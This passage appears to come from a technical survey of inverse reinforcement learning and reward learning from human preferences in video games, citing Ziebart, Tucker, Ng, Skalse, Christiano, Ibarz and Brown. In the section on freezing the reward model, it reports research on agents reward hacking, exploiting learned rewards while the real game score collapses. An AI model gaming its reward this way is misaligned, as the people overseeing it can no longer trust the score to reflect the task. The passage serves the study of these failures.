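Assigning probabilities to whole paths rather than individual inputs changes the predictions. A common alternative gives each input a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the best return available after that input. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models on three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The input-by-input model splits the probability equally at the first turn, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. Moving a fork in a level can therefore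 change the second model's predictions, even if the routes remain equally good.

The method was tested on taxi drivers rather than game players. It used over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh to infer how much they disliked different kinds of road and turn. Given the start and end of 7,403 trips it had not seen, the model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%, and the input-by-input model scored 77.3%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from assuming that drivers want to arrive quickly, an assumption a person could have written down without any inference.

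### Using a classifier as the reward

All these methods use features chosen by a person who already knows that coins or left turns might matter. A program that learns from screen images has to find its own features, and most attempts since about 2016 have used an *adversarial* method, which trains two neural networks against each other.

One network is the agent's policy, and the other is a classifier that estimates whether a state and an input came from the demonstrations or from the agent. The agent receives a higher reward for play that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. As the agent improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences. The two networks are trained alternately until the classifier can do no better than chance.

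Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, used a version called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which the classifier has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

D is the estimated probability that the demonstrator, rather than the agent, produced input a in state s, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would choose that input, and f is the learned reward. Suppose the agent jumps half the time in some state and exp(f) for jumping there is 0.8. Then D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, so the classifier rates a jump there as more likely to have come from the demonstrator. Training raises the agent's probability of jumping. When that probability reaches 0.8, D is 0.5, and the classifier rates the demonstrator and the agent as equally likely sources of the jump.

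In theory, f ends up equal to the logarithm of the best policy's probability for each input. This is also the input's *advantage*, or how much its value exceeds the state's overall value. So f, like a shogi evaluation, may already include the consequences of an input along with the player's aims. A network given only the state can't represent an advantage this way. Tucker and colleagues tried both this kind of network and one that is also given the input.

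Video games are hard for methods that infer rewards from observed play. After standard processing, an Atari screen sequence consists of 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a demanding simulated humanoid robot task. Rewards can also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. And there are often several good ways to play that can't be combined. If some demonstrations dodge an obstacle to the left and others to the right, a reward network that fails to distinguish them may produce an agent that moves a little each way and crashes.

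The demonstrations came from an agent trained on each game's true reward, not from people. This makes the test easier in one respect than learning from human play, because the agent was trained to maximise a single reward. The method learned from eight runs. The researchers then measured how many points the new agent scored under the true reward, which it had never seen.

The unmodified method never did better than random play on Atari games. Tucker and colleagues made three main changes:

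- They trained the classifier on the agent's play from several recent rounds, instead of only the latest 1,024 steps.
- They rescaled the reward after each update, so that its average and spread stayed the same while the agent was learning.
- In some runs, they first compressed each image into a short list of numbers with a network trained on random play. They designed this network to preserve small moving objects, because ordinary versions sometimes lost the ball in Pong.

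| Game | Demonstrator | Unmodified method | Best modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher: move a paddle to catch falling blocks | Trained agent | Some points | Close to the demonstrator |
| Enduro: an Atari car race | Trained agent, over 400 points | 0, the same as random play | Some points, far below the demonstrator |

In Catcher, most of the improvement came from training the classifier on more data. Compressing the images made no difference, perhaps because they were simple, and results varied a lot between runs. In Enduro, the agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. Play in which the car accelerates differs from random play in nearly every frame, whereas a near-collision is brief and involves only a few pixels. This may be why the classifier learned to recognize acceleration but not near-collisions.

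Tucker and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had memorised the eight runs by testing it on new runs by the same demonstrator. If the agent already plays like the demonstrator, a classifier that hasn't memorised its training runs should label about half of the new ones as the agent's. A higher figure means that it is rejecting good play because those frames weren't in its training set. Larger training sets reduced this error sharply in both games. In Enduro, compression reduced it even more, but the size of the training set had more effect on how well the agent played, so overfitting was only part of the problem.

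According to Tucker and colleagues, the only previous attempt to use inverse reinforcement learning on video games, by Eiji Uchibe, rarely did better than copying the demonstrator's inputs. At the time, programs that received the true reward already outperformed people on 70% of Atari games, so the main obstacle was finding the reward.

Some later work changed the type of evidence used rather than the algorithm. T-REX, a 2019 method, uses rankings of demonstrations, and Sun and van der Schaar classify it with methods that learn from preferences.

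### Stability and speed since 2018

The adversarial method is unstable because the classifier's task changes whenever the agent improves, and the agent's reward changes whenever the classifier changes. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) limit how far the reward can move at each update. They prove that a small enough update always makes the demonstrations more probable under the resulting policy, if the program can compute the best policy for each reward exactly.

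No program can compute the cautious updates exactly in a complicated game, so the practical algorithm, PIRO, approximates them with adjustable step sizes. PIRO matched or beat the best earlier methods on simulated robots and on a task that modelled real animal behaviour, and its training was considerably more stable.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the back-and-forth altogether. They begin by training a *diffusion policy*, a model that produces an action by starting from random noise and correcting it step by step. If the model is given a slightly wrong action, the direction of its correction shows which nearby actions the demonstrator would have preferred. From these directions the method estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a, and then V(s), the value of the state.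 It can then calculate the reward as

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. This last step separates what the demonstrator wants now from what the action makes possible later, which a fitted board-game evaluation leaves mixed together. The method trained two to three times as fast as the quickest alternatives in most tests, which included mazes and simulated robot hands, and its rewards were as good or better.

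Both advances address difficulties that Tucker and colleagues encountered, but the newer method wouldn't transfer directly to an NES game. Its corrections depend on actions that can change by a small amount, like the angle of a robot's joint. A controller button is either down or up, so a press can't be adjusted slightly.

### What World of Warcraft players want

Most of this research aims to produce an agent that plays well. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2018) uses the same mathematics to describe players. It studies World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game where thousands of people share a world and can fight monsters, complete quests, compete or join lasting groups called guilds. The data recorded the movements of more than 70,000 players on one server every ten minutes for three years.

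They took five motives from earlier surveys of players and gave each one a measure. Their method then inferred how much weight players placed on each:

| Motive | Measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visits to areas for fighting other players | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to areas that involve teamwork | 0.16 |
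| Escapism | Length of the session and number of days played in a row | 0.12 |

The calculation has two stages. For each motive i, a neural network estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total that a player could collect by taking action a and then pursuing only that motive. An action here means staying in the current zone or moving to another. The second stage looks for weights φ under which the players' actual moves score at least as well as the alternatives:

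minimise Σ ξ, subject to φ · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) ≥ −ξ for every alternative a′.

The allowance ξ lets a recorded move fall short of the best one, with a penalty. Neither ξ nor the weights can be negative, and the weights add up to 1. Both stages use only recorded data, so the method needs no simulator, which is essential for a game whose state depends on thousands of other people.

With these weights, the model predicted 56.5% of the players' moves from a list of sometimes more than a hundred zones. Accuracy was 45.9% when Wang and colleagues assumed that players cared only about advancement. Fitting values directly to the players' choices, much as the board-game programs did, gave 47.2%, and a simple classifier trained to copy the moves gave 31.0%. Small random errors in the weights lowered the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 52.5%. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, predicting that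 a player will still be in the same zone ten minutes later.

Wang and colleagues go too far when they interpret the weights as shares of a player's total motivation, with advancement accounting for 40%. The measures have different units, and counting visits to competitive areas in tens instead of ones would change the weight on competition even if the players behaved the same way.

Comparisons between groups are safer because the units stay the same. Players below level 50 put more weight on advancement than those above it. Priests, whose spells mostly help others, put more weight on relationships, and warriors put more on advancement. Guild members also put more weight on relationships than other players, but this is nearly circular because the measure of relationships is time spent in a guild.

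The weights also changed over time. The weights on advancement and competition rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. Players who had already reached level 70 could now gain ten more levels. Their underlying wishes may not have changed, in which case a method that fully separated rewards from circumstances would have attributed the difference to the new rules.

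In the first stage, each Qᵢ is estimated as if the player will pursue only one motive from then on. The second stage adds these estimates together. Just before the fork in the maze, a player who cares only about coins can get two, and one who cares only about speed can leave in six steps. The weighted sum includes both outcomes, although no route offers two coins in six steps. The model therefore overestimates what a player could have achieved when motives conflict.

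Wang and colleagues point to a more basic difficulty, which is that the model can't distinguish players who enjoy quests from those who don't know a faster way to advance. Some people spent hundreds of hours doing quests by themselves and hardly gained any levels, and either explanation may apply to them. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) measures differences in playing style directly, but leaves the question of motive open. An experiment could help answer it by showing some of these players a faster route to the next level. Those who wanted levels should take it, while those who liked the quests should carry on as before.

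## Why many rewards fit the same play

It is unclear what the solitary questers in World of Warcraft wanted, and the same problem arises in much simpler games. Suppose a level has a flag ten steps from the start and a coin halfway along the path. In every recording, the player picks up the coin and goes on to the flag. The player may value coins, or may want only the flag and pick up the coin because it is on the way.

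The argument that a recording can't settle such questions by itself has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A recording contains the player's inputs and their results, but not the reward behind them.
2. A reward function explains the inputs if no other policy would earn a higher return under it.
3. For any reward function, there are others with exactly the same best policies.
4. If one of these explains the recording, they all do, so the choice between them has to rest on something outside the recording.

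Premise 2 assumes that the player makes no mistakes, which is generous to the program. Premise 3 needs a proof.

### Changes that leave the best play unchanged

Doubling every reward does not change any decision, and neither does adding a constant k to the reward at every step if the game never ends. The constant raises every policy's return by the same amount, k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, one extra point per step adds 10 to each return. A reward that is the same at every step therefore fits any recording, because all policies earn the same return. If touching the flag ends the game, however, adding a point per step favours staying away from the flag, and subtracting one favours reaching it quickly.

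A much larger family of changes comes from *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over the first T steps of play, the discounted total of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)].

All but two of the terms cancel, as in learnfun's weights, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The return of every policy therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where play began, so a policy that was best before the change is still best after it. Since the terms cancel along every path, the result also holds when chance affects the game.

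Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling can alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the game.

Shaping can make a reward function seem to encourage something that it doesn't. Suppose the original function rewards only reaching the flag, and Φ is 5 once the player has the coin and 0 otherwise, returning to 0 when the game ends. With γ at 0.9, shaping adds 4.5 for picking up the coin, subtracts 0.5 on each of the next four steps, and subtracts 5 on the step that reaches the flag. Discounted to the moment of pick-up, these terms sum to 4.5 − 1.55 − 2.95 = 0. The new function gives a large positive reward for picking up the coin, but it leads to exactly the same play as a reward for the flag alone.

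### What shaping means for progress signals

A progress signal is a natural choice for Φ. In the small platform game with the ledge, let Φ be the tile number and let the reward consist only of its discounted changes. A character who stands at the wall on tile 7 earns 0.9 × 7 − 7 = −0.7 on every step, for a total of −7. If the character instead walks back, reaches the flag and stays there forever, the total is also −7. Over an unlimited horizon, no policy scores higher than any other under this reward.

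It can still affect the choices of a program that adds up rewards over a limited number of steps. After T steps the total is 0.9ᵀΦ(s_T) − 7, so a program that looks exactly seven steps ahead chooses the route that puts it on tile 8 after the seventh step. The end of an episode can have the same effect. If play stops at the flag and the program uses Φ = 10 for the final tile, finishing in nine steps gives a total of 0.9⁹ × 10 − 7, or about −3.1, which is better than standing still.

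Playfun's objective isn't exactly of this form, since it ignores the size of each change, but it also scores a future by comparing the memory snapshot at its end with the current one. The length of the futures is therefore effectively part of the objective, which may be why Murphy's 800-frame limit mattered so much.

The discount inside the formula is important. If the reward is the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent still discounts, the total becomes

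−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …],

which favours reaching high values early. The change in score that most Atari experiments use is a real objective for this reason.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-written progress rewards to additions that don't come from a potential. The Pokémon Red agent that paced between two tiles fits this description. Under a potential, the agent loses whatever it gained by stepping from one tile to the other when it steps back, apart from discounting, so a rule that rewards the move in both directions can't come from a potential. Ng and colleagues also give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

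A proper potential can still help a program that learns by trial and error. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding shaping rewards has the same effect on the learner's updates as using Φ to set its initial estimates of how good each input is. The progress signal gives the program a better first guess about where to go, which the program then corrects through experience.

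### What more recordings can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate three reasons why a program may fail to identify a player's reward:

- *No behaviour distinguishes the rewards.* Doubling all rewards is an example. This is harmless, because the two versions agree about every decision.
- *The recordings aren't varied enough.* The rewards would lead to different play in some other level, but nobody has recorded the player there.
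- *The player makes mistakes.* The program can't tell whether an input reflects what the player wants or a failure to get it.

The coin on the path mostly illustrates the lack of variety. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the coin adds c points, and going around the coin would take two extra steps. The recordings then fit any c of −2 or more, so the player may even mildly dislike coins. A few new levels would narrow the range. If the player takes four extra steps to get a coin but not eight, c is between 4 and 8.

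Suppose the player wrongly believes that the flag won't count without the coin. This player will make long detours for coins, just like someone who values them highly, and recordings from a hundred more levels will show the same detours. Telling the player the truth and watching again might help. But to interpret the result, we have to assume that well-informed players do what they want, which no recording establishes.

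### Aims and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann make this point precise by splitting a player into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the player's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the program fully knows π and the game, so extra recordings would add nothing.

Any reward function at all fits some planner. At least four pairs fit the player with the coin:

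| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| Coins and the flag | Competently |
| Nothing, since the reward is 0 everywhere | By doing exactly this, whatever the reward |
| To press exactly these buttons, for 1 point each time | By taking the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid coins and the flag | By always doing what is worst for that aim |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the shortest program for the sensible pair in the first row produces the player's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into the pair in the second or third row. The programs for these empty explanations therefore can't be much longer than the program for the sensible one. Reversing two signs in the sensible pair's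 program gives the last row, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the empty ones, because a realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture, because simplicity already fails to rule out the reversed reward.

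One reply is that length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result is false in some languages. For example, a language could have a one-character name for the sensible pair, but its designer would already have known the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, which seems fair.

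A better reply is that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. Learnfun has one built in, namely that winning makes some value in memory go up. For most games, we can also safely assume that the player wants to win by the game's own rules, which rules out the last row of the table. That assumption is much weaker for World of Warcraft, where players choose their own aims.

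Some evidence also suggests that a partly correct model of the player's mistakes is useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes experiments by another group in which errors in the inferred reward fell as the model of the player improved. It also describes an attempt to learn players' biases from data, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

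### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

A program that only has to play well doesn't need the player's exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Let f(R) be the evidence that a player with reward R would produce, and g(R) whatever the program needs, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

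f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour, given unlimited data and a finite number of states. The answer depends on how the player chooses:

| How the player chooses | What rewards that fit the same behaviour have in common, in the same game |
|---|---|
| Noisily, with better inputs more likely (two standard models) | They rank all policies identically |
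| Perfectly, using every best input some of the time | They have the same best policies, but usually rank the others differently |
| Perfectly, but never using some of the best inputs | They may not even have the same best policies |

A player who makes occasional mistakes reveals more than a perfect one, if the program models the mistakes correctly. A player who values the coin loses more by dawdling before picking it up than just afterwards, so mistakes should become more common once the coin is gone. If the player wants only the flag, mistakes should become steadily rarer along the whole path. If both players were perfect, their recordings would be identical. The constant reward also fails under the noisy models, because a player with that reward would press buttons completely at random.

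For the noisy models, the fitting rewards differ only by shaping and by what Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*. This includes moving reward between the possible results of an input while keeping the average the same, and making any change to the reward for events that can't happen. In a deterministic game, each input has only one result, so S′-redistribution can only change the reward for impossible events.

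If the model of the player is right, a program that replays the same level can use any reward that fits the observed play. It will pick up the coin on its way to the flag whether or not the inferred reward gives points for coins.

A reward that works on one level may fail on a new one. If the coin in the new level is four steps off the path, a program rewarded only for reaching the flag will go straight past it. Even a correct reward for the old level may not help if it assigns numbers to particular places. To apply to new levels, the reward has to refer to features such as "on a coin", and the recording doesn't determine which features matter.

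Changing the rules can make the problem worse. Suppose the player now loses a life by touching a coin. This couldn't happen in the recorded game, so the recording puts no limit on the reward for it, and a fitted function might give a million points for it. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the rules change in just one state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs as far apart in the new game as their measure allows. That measure ignores shaping and scale, and gives a distance of 0 only to rewards that rank all policies identically.

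They prove a similar result for a change in the discount rate, unless inputs have no effect on what happens next. The disguised coin reward shows why. The points it adds and subtracts cancel exactly when γ is 0.9. For an agent with γ at 0.5, collecting the coin is worth about 3.9 points at the moment of pick-up, so the agent will go out of its way to get it. An agent that doesn't discount loses 2.5 points by collecting the coin, so it does better to avoid it.

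These results show that success in a new game isn't guaranteed, but they don't predict failure. A method biased towards small rewards on a few sensible features is unlikely to infer a million-point bonus for dying. However, the bias rules out that reward, and the player's behaviour does not.

Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the model of the player can be. With their noisy models, a program can misjudge how noisy the player is and still rank policies correctly, but it can make no other error. If the program needs only the best policy, then under one of these models, Boltzmann rationality, it is enough that the player tries every input sometimes and chooses the best ones most often in each state. Assuming the wrong discount rate or slightly wrong game rules can lead to very large errors. An exact emulator ensures that the rules are right, but nobody knows a player's discount rate.

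### Several imperfect players

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids modelling mistakes in detail. Its method uses a declared limit, ε, on how far each player's return could fall short of the best possible. The program keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits.

Suppose each step takes 1 point off a player's score, and a coin worth c points lies on a two-step detour. One player fetches the coin and another doesn't, and each scores within 1 point of the best possible. For the player who fetches it, 2 − c can't exceed 1, so c is at least 1. For the other, c − 2 can't exceed 1, so c is at most 3. At least one player may be making a mistake, but their choices together place the coin's value between 1 and 3 points.

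Adding a player can never enlarge the set of remaining rewards if the old limits stay in place. Kim and colleagues show that it definitely shrinks if

ε < α / |Z|,

where Z is the set of state and input combinations in the earlier recordings, and α is the share of the new player's discounted time spent outside it. If the earlier recordings cover 100 combinations and the new player spends 20% of the time elsewhere, ε has to be below 0.002. This is less severe than it looks, because they scale the rewards to add up to 1 across the whole game. The condition is also sufficient rather than necessary.

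The remaining rewards can provably come close to those that would explain a perfect player, even if no player in the data is close to perfect. For this to hold, the players' limits must together rule out every seriously wrong reward. On specially constructed data, a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the players both kept a fixed error that this approach avoided. Experiments in a grid world and in training language models agreed with the theory.

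A constant reward always fits the observed play, because no player can fall short under it, so Kim and colleagues need further conditions to select a useful reward. The guarantees also require the declared limits to be correct. If someone sets ε too low for a weak player, the program may exclude the true reward. Each limit is a normative assumption stated as a number, but other people can inspect and dispute it.

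### Fixing a baseline

Another way to get a single answer is to fix part of the reward in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method called GenPQR, which assumes a noisy player who uses each input at least some of the time. The person applying the method specifies the average reward in each state under some reference way of playing. In a simple version, the reference is pressing nothing, and its reward is set to 0 in every state. Exactly one reward function then fits the player's policy.

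The method first estimates how likely the player is to choose each input, π(a | s). With the baseline at 0, it then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γE[Q(s′, nothing)]

and calculates the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing). If a player in some state jumps 80% of the time and presses nothing 20% of the time, and the future doesn't matter, the reward for jumping is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. When γ is above 0, the calculation also accounts for where each input leads.

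The baseline makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. If time is short and waiting carries a penalty, setting the reward for waiting to 0 is a mistake that the method can't detect. Comparing policies in the same game requires no baseline. The theory shows that log π(a | s) can itself serve as the reward, although it only records the player's habits. The baseline matters when someone changes the rules or the discount rate, or wants to interpret the numbers. Skalse and Abate find that behaviour alone gives no guarantee in those same situations.

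### Players who are still learning

Most of these results assume that the player's policy is fixed, but people improve during a recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that watches someone learn and tries to infer the reward at every step.

A *no-regret* learner is a player whose average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. If such a player repeatedly faces the same choice, a program observing the play can assume that the player's latest input is the best one. The program's total loss is then at most 1 more than the player's, on a scale where the loss from a single choice is at most 1. But no method can reliably find out how much better the best input is. For example, a player who tries two routes and settles on the one with a coin shows that this route is better, but not whether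 it is better by 1 point or by 100.

A noisy learner's choices reveal more about the rewards. The learner's estimates approach the true rewards, but it still sometimes picks the worse route, more often when the difference in reward is small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a program can recover these differences from how often the player chooses each input, if it knows how noisy the player is and fixes the total of the rewards. It is still an open question whether a program can also guarantee a close match to the player's eventual choice probabilities.

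The program that copies the latest input can lose up to 1 point per state on top of the player's own loss. An NES game has far more possible states than a recording has frames, so this limit guarantees nothing for raw memory snapshots. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the player has time to improve, but someone new to a game may still be working out what the coins do when a one-minute recording ends.

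## Learning rewards from comparisons between stretches of play

A beginner's recording contains many mistakes, and a program that infers a reward from it may treat them as intentional. If the beginner makes twelve recordings and ranks them, the program also has evidence about what counts as an improvement. It can then look for a reward that would be higher still for play better than the best recording. Ranking takes less skill than playing, since someone who can't finish a level can usually tell which of two attempts went better.

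Comparisons also rule out a constant reward, which fits any single recording but can't rank one clip above another of equal length because it gives both the same total. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) calculates that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, each randomly chosen comparison removes about half of the remaining candidate reward functions. Seven comparisons would then remove more than 99% of them. Real comparisons remove fewer because they tend to repeat information from earlier ones.

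### From a preference to a loss

Almost all of these methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. A neural network, the *reward model*, predicts a reward for each moment of play. Let R(A) be the sum of its predictions over clip A. The model assumes that a person chooses each clip with a probability proportional to exp(R), so

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

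This is the maximum entropy formula with only two paths to choose between, so it doesn't require summing over every possible way of playing the game.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ [μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A)],

where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ if they called it a tie.

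In the small platform game with the ledge, clip A shows the character walking back from the wall, and clip B shows it standing there. A reward model that has so far followed the tile number might give A a total of 1 and B a total of 2. It would then predict that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If the person does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The slope of the loss is −0.73 for R(A) and +0.73 for R(B), so a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the totals to 1.73 and 1.27. The predicted probability of choosing A rises to 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49. If the person had chosen B, each total would have moved by only 0.27.

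People also sometimes press the wrong button. If the reward totals for two stretches differ by 8 and the person picks the lower one, the loss is about 8, and a single slip can distort the fit. The usual correction is to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time and replace P with 0.9P + 0.05, so that no answer can add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

### Asking people while the agent learns

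Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An agent plays to maximise the predicted reward while people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its play, and the reward model is continually adjusted to fit their answers. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair and made about 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games.

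In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with this feedback than a standard learning program with the real score. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing a car, even before it earned points. Strictly speaking, they were judging value rather than reward, which was more useful to an agent that had just started learning. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its tiles, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because such short clips are confusing.

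When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Comparisons are of little use if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore gave the agent a few games played by an expert tester to copy before it began to learn from comparisons. They blacked out the on-screen score and withheld the signals for losing a life or ending a game.

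The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program answered in place of a person and always chose the clip that earned more points. In some experiments, the researchers added about 1,000 automatic labels that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the early agent.

| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | Same learner with the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
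| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned-reward scores come from the full schedule with automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues count the Enduro and Pong scores as superhuman. The Breakout score also exceeds the expert's best score of 79, but Breakout results varied widely depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel behind the bricks.

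About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made play much worse unless the automatic labels were included. Demonstrations mattered most in games that require long exploration. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. They worsened play in Enduro because the expert was not very good at it. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

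### How well the learned reward fits

As with playfun, a low score can come from a flawed inferred objective or from the agent's failure to maximise it. When people provide the labels, it can also come from labelling mistakes or from a labeller who wants something other than points. To separate these causes, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the predicted reward against the real score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With the program's labels, predicted reward and real score agreed fairly well in most games, especially over the longer stretches.

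Comparisons carry little information about how much better one clip is than another. Ten points against eleven gives the same label as ten against a hundred, and the model can learn the difference only if its training data also includes clips with scores in between. This was one problem in Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and collects divers. The comparisons didn't convey how much more bringing all the divers to the surface is worth than continuing to shoot. The agent never learned to surface, and it scored far below the same learner trained on the real points.

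Human labels beat the program's labels only in Beamrider. They were about as good in most games but clearly worse in three:

- In Montezuma's Revenge, the person marked deaths as bad, although the game's score doesn't penalise them, and the agent became passive.
- In Pong and Breakout, the person gave priority to hitting the ball. The agent sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart.

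Murphy's inferred objective left out Mario's lives, and Mario jumped into a pit. The Montezuma's Revenge agent had the opposite problem, because its penalty for dying outweighed its reasons to move. People also made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their labels. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the program's labels, performance barely fell in most games, but it did fall in Montezuma's Revenge.

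### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose steeply while the real score collapsed, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

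An agent can exploit a learned reward model partly because the predicted rewards match the game's score only roughly over short stretches, and some games let the agent collect a badly timed reward repeatedly. Continued labelling tends to correct this. Once the agent exploits such a reward often, clips of it turn up for comparison, the labeller rejects them and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although performance still dipped at times during live training, particularly with noisy labels.

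This is a problem for a program that has only old recordings, because it cannot collect new labels and so its reward model is fixed from the start.

### T-REX: ranked recordings

T-REX works under exactly this restriction. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start with about a dozen recordings in order from worst to best. Their method has four steps:

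1. Pick two recordings and cut a snippet of the same length from each.
2. Label the snippet from the higher-ranked recording as the better one.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Train an agent on the finished reward model.

The first three steps amount to *binary classification*, which means sorting examples into two classes. Each example is a pair of snippets, labeled by which one came from the better recording. These steps need only screen images, so T-REX doesn't need the player's inputs or an emulator until the last step. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods have to work out good play again for every candidate reward, but T-REX does so only once.

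Many of the labels are wrong, because a snippet from the better recording can show worse play than the snippet it is compared with. The method relies on these errors averaging out. It also never starts the snippet from the better recording earlier than the other one, which favours rewards that rise as the game goes on.

In the main Atari test, the recordings came from a learning program that the researchers had saved at twelve stages of its training. They ranked the recordings by real score and hid the score and number of lives from the reward model. They then repeated the test with rankings from paid online workers, who watched pairs of videos.

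| Game | Best recording | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Pairs people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
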